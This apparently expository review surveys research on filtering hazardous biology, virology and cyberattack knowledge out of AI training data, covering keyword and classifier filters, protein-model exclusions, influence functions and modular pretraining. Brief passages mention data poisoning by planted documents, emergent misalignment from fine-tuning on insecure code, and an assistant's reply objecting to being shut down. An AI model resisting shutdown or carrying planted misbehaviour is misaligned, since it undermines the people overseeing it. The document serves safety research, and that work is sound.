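Developers who cannot improve their classifier can lower its threshold and accept more false alarms. Rathi and Radford tried this with thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. The most aggressive thresholds removed nearly all the medical text but also a lot of harmless text, and the models did worse on everything. With more training compute, however, the models came closer to knowing little medicine but much about other subjects. A large model can still learn biology from the remaining text because the web covers most harmless subjects many times over, whereas almost no medical text remains.

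Setting the threshold this low works only where the harmless knowledge is repeated elsewhere. A filter could remove three-quarters of the pages on school biology and still leave plenty, but a filter for bell-founding might remove every good account of how bronze shrinks.

The classifier also doesn't need perfect training examples. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the document or sentence it came from, their token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on careful labels. Token classifiers trained on the output of a weaker classifier made fewer mistakes than it did, while document classifiers trained the same way made more. This is encouraging for hazardous subjects, because good labels for them are scarce.

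Researchers disagree about whether filtering works better as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it became more effective with each increase in model size, up to 1.8 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues expect it to become less effective. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In that research, the number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. If missed documents work the same way, a classifier that misses a fixed share of the harmful documents will protect less as the collection grows, because more get through. But an attacker designs planted documents to have an effect, and learning medicine probably takes far more than a few hundred ordinary pages. Both findings may be right, for different kinds of skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge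 that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed. Their models were thousands of times smaller than the largest now in use, so their experiments can't settle the question for those models.

### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

Even a classifier with perfect precision and recall might not produce a perfect filter because, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, text that carries medical knowledge is not always the text that makes a model better at medicine. A list of a hospital's visiting hours is arguably about medicine but teaches none of it. A page on how to weigh uncertain evidence may improve a model's diagnoses without mentioning illness. Under the definition it was given, the classifier would be correct not to flag that page, so the omission would not lower its F1 score.

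If a developer treats a list of prerequisites as a list of topics, a classifier can also miss relevant knowledge in material on other topics. For example, a bell-founder's mould may be made partly of clay, and potters know a lot about how clay cracks as it dries, but a classifier that looks for bell-founding won't flag potters' manuals. Similarly, a filter for checks would have kept the ordinary chess from which Marosi and Antal's models learned most of how players answer a check.

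When Rathi and Radford filtered the same share of tokens with each of several classifiers, the ones with higher F1 generally gave better filters, so recognising medical knowledge was at least a good approximation to recognising what teaches medicine. But medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, while a skill such as attacking computer systems depends more on general programming. A classifier for text about attacks could score very well and still leave the general programming text in place. Rathi and Radford, like Chen and colleagues, suggest choosing text by its measured influence on the skill instead of by its subject.

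Developers also can't rely indefinitely on a labeller that knows more than the model they are training. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A laboratory training the world's most capable model has no better model to provide labels, and has to judge which text would be useful to a model that may understand the subject better than the classifier does.

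## How much must be removed, and what harmless ability is lost with it?

A developer with an accurate classifier still has to decide how much to withhold. A narrow exclusion might cover little more than the bell-founders' manuals, while a broad one might cover everything written about casting bronze. The broad exclusion is more likely to block every way of learning the skill, but it also removes more harmless knowledge. Researchers have tried broader and narrower exclusions in language models and protein models, and they disagree about whether the protection is worth the loss.

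### Removing a twelfth of the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web. The final training phase used the last 50 billion, which included a larger share of scientific papers and of questions with answers.

The researchers had a language model extract key terms for their filter and then check each one again. They then kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances in a collection of biology papers were in the hazard-related ones. This left 6,178 terms, including some very general ones, such as "bioinformatics".

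The strong filter used this list alone and removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final phase it removed only 4.96 per cent, because a classifier checked the documents the list had flagged. The names are a little misleading, since the two filters treated ten-elevenths of the training data identically. A third version used the classifier in both phases.

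| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The hazard questions come from WMDP's biology section. For the version with the options shown, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models had all picked the right answer without seeing the question. For the version with the options hidden, they compared the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, without showing it the answers together.

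Guessing would give 25 per cent in both versions. The filtered models scored about that with the options hidden, but with the options shown they kept between 50 and 58 per cent of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Part of what they kept may come from a general ability to rule out unlikely answers, and part from ordinary biology, which the filter was supposed to spare. Unfamiliarity with the test format probably doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one of each extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap remained.

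Scores on the high-school and college biology questions changed only slightly. Kyle O'Brien later said that, overall, performance fell to nearly random on the hazard questions without a notable loss on the biology exams.

The developer may not have had to remove a twelfth of the documents. The classifier gave each document a probability of being relevant, and the weak filter removed anything above about 1 per cent. With the threshold at 50 per cent, the same classifier removed only 0.94 per cent of the web documents. It therefore rated only about one in nine of the documents that the keyword list removed as more likely than not to be relevant. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with the 50 per cent threshold but left it out of their comparison of filters, so we can't tell from their results whether removing that ninth would have been enough.

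The other eight-ninths included a lot of harmless text. Even the weak filter, which used a classifier, removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also removed research on hepatitis B and lung transplant rejection. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably had high false-positive rates, but they did not measure precision on the training data.

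### Filling the gap with harmless biology

A model trained on filtered data might do worse simply because it was trained on less text. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by training every model on the same number of tokens, repeating some of the remaining text for the filtered models.

That keeps the amount of text constant but changes the mixture, because a biology filter removes scientific papers far more often than recipes or sports reports. In the weak filter's final phase, the researchers therefore replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. Much of the replacement was presumably science close to the excluded subject. O'Brien has since said that replacing flagged documents with additional general biology undid most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

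The scores in the table are consistent with this. The model with the weak filter nearly matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge, while the model with the strong filter fell 1.7 points behind. But the weak filter also removed less text in the final phase, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the replacement from the benefit of removing less. Each model was also trained only once, so the 1.7-point difference may be partly chance.

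Replacing the removed text requires enough harmless text about neighbouring subjects. General biology has plenty, but a narrow craft such as bell-founding may not, and more text about metalwork in general would not make up for the loss.

### Widening an exclusion step by step

Nobody can say exactly where hazardous biology begins in written text, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* could widen an exclusion in exact steps because it used the organism labels in protein databases.

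A protein is a chain of amino acids, which databases write as a string of letters. During training, the model sees strings with some of the letters hidden and predicts the hidden ones, so its loss works in the same way as a language model's. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 50 million sequences. They compared four exclusions, each of which contained the narrower ones:

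- Virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent of the sequences.
- Virus families that infect any eukaryote (0.26 per cent).
- All viruses (0.88 per cent).
- All viruses, together with proteins from other organisms whose sequences closely resemble viral ones (4.77 per cent).

They trained the largest model only with the two widest exclusions. They also defined two smaller groups, influenza A and the "pathogens of concern" on official export-control and biosecurity lists, but used these only for testing.

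In the models with 650 million weights, the narrowest exclusion raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest exclusion removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161, or 1.6 times as much. Removing all viruses changed the average loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

The effect also depended on the size of the model. Removing all viruses raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest, mainly because the smallest model learned little about viral proteins even without a filter. Removing the non-viral relatives as well made no detectable difference in the two smallest models, but it raised the loss by a further 0.036 at 650 million weights and 0.086 at 3 billion. This is probably because the larger models could learn something about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms.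 If so, larger models may need a wider exclusion than small ones.

These results come from one fairly short training run per model. At 650 million weights, the effect of the widest exclusion was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made it larger.

### The label did not predict the damage

The average over all viral proteins hides large differences between groups of viruses. The next table shows how removing all viral proteins affected the model with 650 million weights. Each group excludes the more specific groups below it.

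| Test proteins from | Rise in loss | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Viruses that infect humans | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Most of the lost performance was on human viruses that are not on the official lists, and most of that was on one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the rise in loss among the families with enough test sequences to compare, but only about 3 per cent of the viral sequences that the researchers had removed. Retroviruses were overrepresented in the test set, which inflates their share of the rise somewhat, but they still made up only 18 per cent of its viral sequences.

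The retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best. Its average loss on them was 1.05, which corresponds to giving the correct amino acid a probability of about 35 per cent. The next best family had a loss of 1.64, or about 19 per cent. In the two largest models, filtering tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. This makes sense, because a filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned.

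Lists of pathogens of concern rank viruses by the danger they pose to people, animals and crops, which is not necessarily related to how much a model learns from their proteins. A developer who chose what to exclude by these labels would have expected the largest effect on the listed viruses, but the effect on influenza A was small. This is not good evidence that the filter let through data it should have removed. The model may have had little ability with influenza A proteins to begin with, and its design is known to be relatively weak on viral proteins, so a better model might lose much more.

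The same could happen with a list of hazardous topics in text. An expert's rating of a topic's danger does not show whether removing the topic will change what the model can do. The amount of text does not show this either, since the retroviruses made up such a small part of what the researchers removed.

Another result supports narrow exclusions. In a model with 650 million weights, excluding the viral families that infect humans had little effect on predictions for other families. Knowledge of one family did not carry over much to the rest, so the developer could remove one and keep the others. Written subjects probably overlap more, since a chemistry textbook helps a reader understand thousands of papers it never mentions.

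### Anthropic's doubts and O'Brien's reply

Anthropic looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data and decided against relying on it. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, wrote on X that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had fairly small effects on the models' abilities. He acknowledged that the idea was attractive, because a model that knew nothing about the subject couldn't give dangerous help even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights.

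Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. This would have made the models much less useful for science, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk justified this loss. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models get better at looking things up. The company preferred classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering out subjects with few harmless uses, or papers on methods of controlling AI systems.

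O'Brien replied that Wei's account was useful but left out details other researchers would need to judge it. Wei had not said how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, or whether the filter was a simple keyword list or something more careful. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or tried to repair the damage with further training on safe data. O'Brien asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

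These gaps matter because the public evidence from Anthropic is more encouraging than Wei's summary. Chen and colleagues had reported that filtering removed a third of their model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions, with no significant loss of harmless ability. Wei might consider a third a small effect. Anthropic might also have obtained worse results later with larger models, but it has not published any.

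Wei and O'Brien may also judge filters by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues counted a filter as successful if a fairly small model could no longer answer specialised questions. Even unfiltered, their model answered only 53 per cent of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly. Anthropic needed confidence that one of the world's most capable models could not give practical help with a weapon. A filter could easily meet O'Brien's standard and fail Anthropic's, because a more capable model can do more with the general science that remains.

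The two kinds of developer also have different alternatives to filtering. Anthropic already screens conversations, so filtering has to add something beyond that. O'Brien was mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose developers cannot screen conversations. Their other option is to publish the hazardous knowledge along with the weights, so they might accept a loss of scientific ability that seems excessive to Anthropic.

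A developer could settle much of this by training several large models, each with a narrower or wider range of material excluded from its training data, and testing them on practical hazardous tasks and on the closest harmless science. Training a model of the size O'Brien used costs tens of thousands of dollars per run, which a large company can afford. But O'Brien said in the same discussion that EleutherAI had not yet studied how the results change with scale because it lacked the computing power.

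### What Kimi K3.1 Pro can show

Moonshot's results come from a much larger model, with around 3 trillion weights. Constantin reported hacking scores of 81 per cent for the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, 90.5 per cent for the unfiltered version and 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3.

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because the removal was supposed to be the main difference between them. The effect looks small partly because the unfiltered version already scored near the top of the scale, but the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. It cancelled about 17 per cent of the improvement over Kimi K3 when measured in percentage points, and about 27 per cent when measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale.

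The comparison with Kimi K3 is much weaker evidence about filtering, because Moonshot changed other things too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model was built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Practice at long programming tasks could well have improved the model's hacking without any text about attacks.

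If Maier is right about the shared base, both versions of K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 had learned about attacks during pretraining. Moonshot could then have withheld only what later training would have added, and the result would be weak evidence about withholding prerequisites from the beginning. Maier appears to infer the shared base from the similar size of the two models, so the shared base is uncertain. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, says that Moonshot removed the data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, but it does not say which stage of training the corpus was for.

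According to InternetUA, Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a more modest aim than making a model that cannot hack. A score of 81 per cent could be compatible with that aim if other available models already score as high.

Moonshot says that the model kept its general programming skills, but the hacking test can't show whether the removal harmed the model's harmless abilities. The best way to check would be to give both versions of the model the same programming tests, which should include finding security flaws in one's own code. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their software, and a model that has become worse at finding flaws for attackers has probably become worse at this too.

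### Losses that broad tests miss

Most researchers look for collateral loss with broad tests, which can easily miss a serious loss in a small area. MMLU, the general knowledge test that O'Brien and colleagues used, covers 57 subjects. If a filter lowered a model's scores by ten points in each of two subjects, the average across all 57, weighted equally, would fall by only 0.35 points.

A change that small can't be distinguished from the effects of other differences between training runs. In LAMBADA, one of O'Brien and colleagues' four general tests, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. The model with the weak filter scored 54.1 per cent, seven points above the unfiltered model. Removing hazardous biology is unlikely to have improved this ability so much, and the score may just be sensitive to small changes in training. The filtered model's average across the four tests was 1.8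 points higher than the unfiltered model's, but nearly all of that came from LAMBADA, so the higher average is weak evidence that filtering improved the model.

Testing the neighbouring subject separately helps, but the exam may not cover the knowledge that was removed. School and college biology is so common on the web that a model can still learn it when a filter removes some of it by mistake. Knowledge of how the body rejects a transplanted lung appears in far fewer places, so a filter can remove much of it without changing any of the model's answers on a school exam. Small exams are also imprecise. Two equally good models that each answer about half of 400 questions correctly can easily score several percentage points apart by chance, though the gap is likely to be somewhat smaller if they tend to fail on the same questions.

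O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both their biology score and their score for other subjects, because these fields overlap heavily with the hazard questions. This is reasonable, since a lower virology score could reflect the loss of either hazardous or harmless knowledge. But it means neither score covers the harmless knowledge most closely related to the hazard, which a filter is likely to damage most.

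The evaluation of the protein models has a similar gap. The widest exclusion removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins because they resembled viral ones. Any unintended harm to the models' performance would probably fall on proteins of that kind, which make up only about 4 per cent of all non-viral proteins. On a large validation set, the exclusion raised the average non-viral loss of the model with 650 million weights by only 0.002. But if the whole increase fell on the proteins that resemble viral ones, their loss would have risen by about 0.05, a third of the rise for viral proteins on the same set. Reporting the loss on those proteins separately would show whether this happened.

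Filters can remove text far from their intended subject, and these losses are easy to miss. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four filters for toxic text on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged. That figure does not apply to flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. The audit also did not involve training any models, so it measured the loss of text and not the loss of ability.

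A general knowledge test would be unlikely to show that a model had read less about transgender people. Similarly, the tests that O'Brien and colleagues used would not show that a model had read less about how Covid affected trade and sport, although their filter removed articles on both. The documents that a filter wrongly removes are therefore a good guide to what the tests should cover. A developer could sort a sample of them by subject, write questions about the harmless ones, and give those questions to models trained with and without the filter.

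It also helps to compare filters that reduce the target capability by the same amount, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. A filter may preserve a model's ability in biology only because it removed too little, so we can't interpret a small loss of harmless ability without knowing how much the target capability fell.

Even perfectly precise removal sacrifices the harmless uses of the removed knowledge. The protein researchers treat worse predictions for viral proteins as a sign that the filter works, but vaccine designers need good predictions for those same proteins. O'Brien suggested that a company could train one model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy further on the removed material for scientists who register to use it. The general model might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student, which would be enough for nearly everyone. The company would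 have to keep the specialist copy's weights private, so scientists who depend on open-weight models still couldn't use it.

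## Can training itself show which data matter?

If training could show which documents a skill came from, a developer would not have to guess how much data to exclude. Researchers have tried two approaches. Training data attribution starts from a finished model and estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. Localisation directs what the model learns about a subject into one part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards.

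### Estimating the influence of one document

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to train the model again without it, but nobody can afford a separate training run for each of millions of documents. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace the retraining with a calculation on a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

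I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, z for a training document, and f for whatever the developer wants to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer to a test question. The rest is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document, which shows how strongly the document pushes each weight, and in which direction.
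- H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push into a movement of the weights. Where the loss curves sharply, the other documents hold the weights in place, and the same push moves them less.
- ∇f(θ) shows how much f changes when each weight moves.

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

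Suppose a model has one parameter, the document's gradient is −6, the curvature is 4 and the gradient of f is 2. The document's influence is then −2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3. This is the rate at which f would rise if training gave the document slightly more weight. In a collection of 1,000 documents, each document has a weight of 1/1,000, so removing this one should lower f by about 0.003. If the curvature were 0.5 instead, the influence would be 24.

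The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also have to extrapolate from a tiny change in a document's weight to removing the document entirely. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers of large models rarely train for that long. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its final state. They expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training.

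This is a serious limitation for finding prerequisites that, like the apprentice's German, matter only while a model is learning a skill. The documents that taught such prerequisites might have little influence on the finished model, even though it would never have learned the skill without them.

### What the influential documents contain

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that had most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared little with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer talks to its departing crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A keyword search for passages about switching off computers would have missed the desert story. Influence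 was also spread over many passages, so removing a handful would probably have changed little.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, using models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero.

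The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions often explained a method. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model always included a formula or code for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others. If a dangerous skill works the same way, much of the text behind it may be general instruction in problem solving, which no developer would want to remove.

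Ranking all of a model's training documents for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining the model, so Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. The sample may have missed rarer and more influential documents. They think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the sample included documents with answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and those documents did not rank highly.

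### Checking the scores by retraining

A model may have learned nothing from a document that looks relevant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore trained pairs of small models, one on a complete collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned it, that model must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

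With the best method, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction in question. For another construction the figure was only 30 per cent, although an ordinary word-matching search found that one perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. With a model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only Paris or only France.

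The facts were also surprisingly hard to remove. The Wikipedia model learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still learned roughly 400 of them. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can sometimes infer a fact from related ones.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence to look for useful text that a human list had left out. They studied 15 grammatical constructions, using hand-written rules to identify direct examples of each. They ranked the other sentences by influence and took the top 60,000, about 2.5 per cent of the training text. They then trained new models without these 60,000 sentences but with the direct examples.

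Removing the influential sentences for a construction lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 constructions in each of five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences that shared vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones, as did removing 60,000 direct examples in the five constructions that had enough of them. Removing the sentences chosen for a different construction lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the influential sentences did not just help the models learn English in general.

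Some of these sentences appear to teach a simpler skill that the tested one builds on. One test checks whether a model uses "themselves" correctly when a long clause separates it from the noun it refers to. The influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which shows the same agreement without the intervening clause. When Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences together, their rules covered a median of only 5.7 per cent of the top 60,000. Filtering by such rules would have left nearly all of the most influential text in place.

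This is the best evidence so far that attribution can find material nobody listed, but it comes from models with 67 million weights. Accuracy generally fell most on constructions the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand whether the rules had missed some direct examples. A fall in accuracy shows only that the sentences helped, not that they were prerequisites.

### Filtering by influence

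Most attempts to filter data by influence have used fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller than pretraining datasets. Some have targeted emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced this behaviour. It also reports that training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model behave worse than training on everything. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some bad examples mattered more than others, although importance declined gradually, with no clear cutoff.

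Influence can also identify unsafe training examples better than a classifier. In one setting of a test called *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the 30 examples with the highest attribution scores improved a model's safety more than removing 30 chosen by a safety classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence to find text that promoted toxic language, then penalised the model during training for learning from it.

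Other results are much less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence scores for this behaviour, then deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples, while keeping the questions, changed the behaviour strongly, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores apparently identified examples that could affect the behaviour, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

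### A hundred documents with the same lesson

Deleting a document can fail to show that it matters if other documents teach the same thing. Suppose that 100 documents explain how bronze shrinks, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of teaching this to the model. The probability that the model learns it is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997 per cent. Removing any one document lowers the probability by about 0.0003 percentage points, so each looks irrelevant. The 100 effects add up to only 0.03 percentage points, yet removing all the documents lowers the probability to zero.

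The standard way to estimate the influence of a group of documents is to add up their separate effects, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They propose a correction that adds a term for every pair of documents. The term is positive when the two documents change the model in similar ways, so a group of near-copies gets a larger total. In six tests on small models, the corrected estimates matched the results of retraining substantially better than the simple sum did.

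The correction helps most when the group's total effect is fairly small. In the bronze example, it would raise the estimate from 0.03 to about 0.18 percentage points, but the true effect is almost 100 points. The correction also requires the developer to specify which documents form the group.

Repetition seems to matter in real models too. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on questions and answers. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how closely its answers matched the originals. The score was 0.062 for a question the model had never trained on, 0.086 for one that appeared once in the training data, and 0.499 for one that appeared along with near-copies. The paper gives only one example of each kind, so part of the gap may come from the choice of questions.

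Training data's importance can be hard to detect when different subjects teach the same skill. If a model can learn to make a mould from either sculptors' or potters' manuals, removing one set changes almost nothing, so both get low importance scores. The model would lose the ability only if both sets were removed. A developer could remove whole groups of documents and retrain, but would first have to suspect that the sculptors' and potters' manuals belonged in the same group.

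### Giving a subject its own part of the network

Localisation avoids scoring documents one at a time. Shilov and colleagues, who reserved part of a network for Spanish and then deleted it, call their method Selective Gradient Masking. In full, it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In the Spanish experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process the result.
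2. The developer sorts the text into three groups: text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, text labelled as harmless, and unlabelled text.
3. When the model trains on labelled text about the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but the algorithm sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights learn.
4. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
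5. On unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The fifth step makes the method useful when labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in Spanish, the model relies heavily on them to predict it, so an unlabelled Spanish story tends to change them most. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients on new stories with all the restrictions turned off. Spanish mainly affected the reserved weights, and English mainly affected the others. But the gradients in the ordinary weights were almost as large for Spanish as for English, so gradient size does not fully explain why so little Spanish remained after deletion.

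They measured the model's remaining knowledge of Spanish by estimating how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to learn as much. For the largest model in this experiment, the amount was between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish, even when 40 per cent of the Spanish had no label. With ordinary filtering the figure is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The share also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, although that range is too narrow to show much about large models.

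A second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of performance on other subjects, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. At the end of training, its performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment was between those of the two filtered models. It had evidently learned from those articles, but learned less of the biology in them than the weakly filtered model.

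The advantage was smaller when the researchers tried to restore the biology knowledge by fine-tuning. Their model took 350 steps to match an unfiltered one, the same as a strictly filtered model and only slightly more than the 325 steps for a weakly filtered one. A model treated with a standard unlearning method took 50. So part of the higher loss on biology may reflect knowledge that was easy to restore.

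### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The four subjects were virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off after training, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A vetted virology laboratory could use the model with the virology module while everyone else used it without.

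When the model trains on virology text, the general part of the network and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the general part learns from it only with a probability that the developer sets, which was one half in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the developer switches the module off. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the general part works well with or without one.

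Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the inverse of a compute slowdown. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means an unfiltered model predicted virology text equally well after half of its training. With every document labelled, GRAM performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data. This held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above, so the results for the largest models are less certain.

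With only half of the training data labelled, GRAM did much better than filtering. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that left the unlabelled text in, but 0.60 is still a slowdown of only about 1.7 times. The measure makes removal look weak in small models, because much of what they need to predict a virology paper is ordinary English. Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only at a model size of 800 million weights. Shilov and colleagues observed that what a model learns from unlabelled Spanish text ends up in the Spanish module, but Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that the same happens with virology.

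Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same research, says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It also says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For instance, if understanding how bronze shrinks depends on general physics, deleting a bell-founding module will not remove that physics.

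### Would a forgotten prerequisite turn up?

Localisation is probably more useful for extending a list of prerequisites than for discovering one. In both tests with missing labels, the unlabelled text came from the same subjects as the labelled text, whereas a prerequisite that nobody thought of has no labelled examples. If a developer labelled bell-founders' manuals but forgot about pottery, text about how clay dries would change the reserved weights only if those weights already helped to predict it. They might, since some of the manuals discuss clay, but neither experiment tested this.

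To test whether training can show which data matter, a researcher could label all of virology except one branch, then check whether deleting the virology module also removed that branch. Comparing the model's loss on each unlabelled document before and after deletion would show which documents depended on the module. The developer would then have candidates for the list of prerequisite knowledge, which deletion alone does not provide.

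Attribution is better suited to discovering prerequisites, because it can start from a test of the skill instead of a list of prerequisites. The developer still needs that test, however. The method in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), for example, requires a small set of known unsafe examples. To apply attribution to a weapons skill, the developer would need hazardous test questions and a model that could already answer them. A large company may have both, and could use one model to decide which data to withhold from the next.

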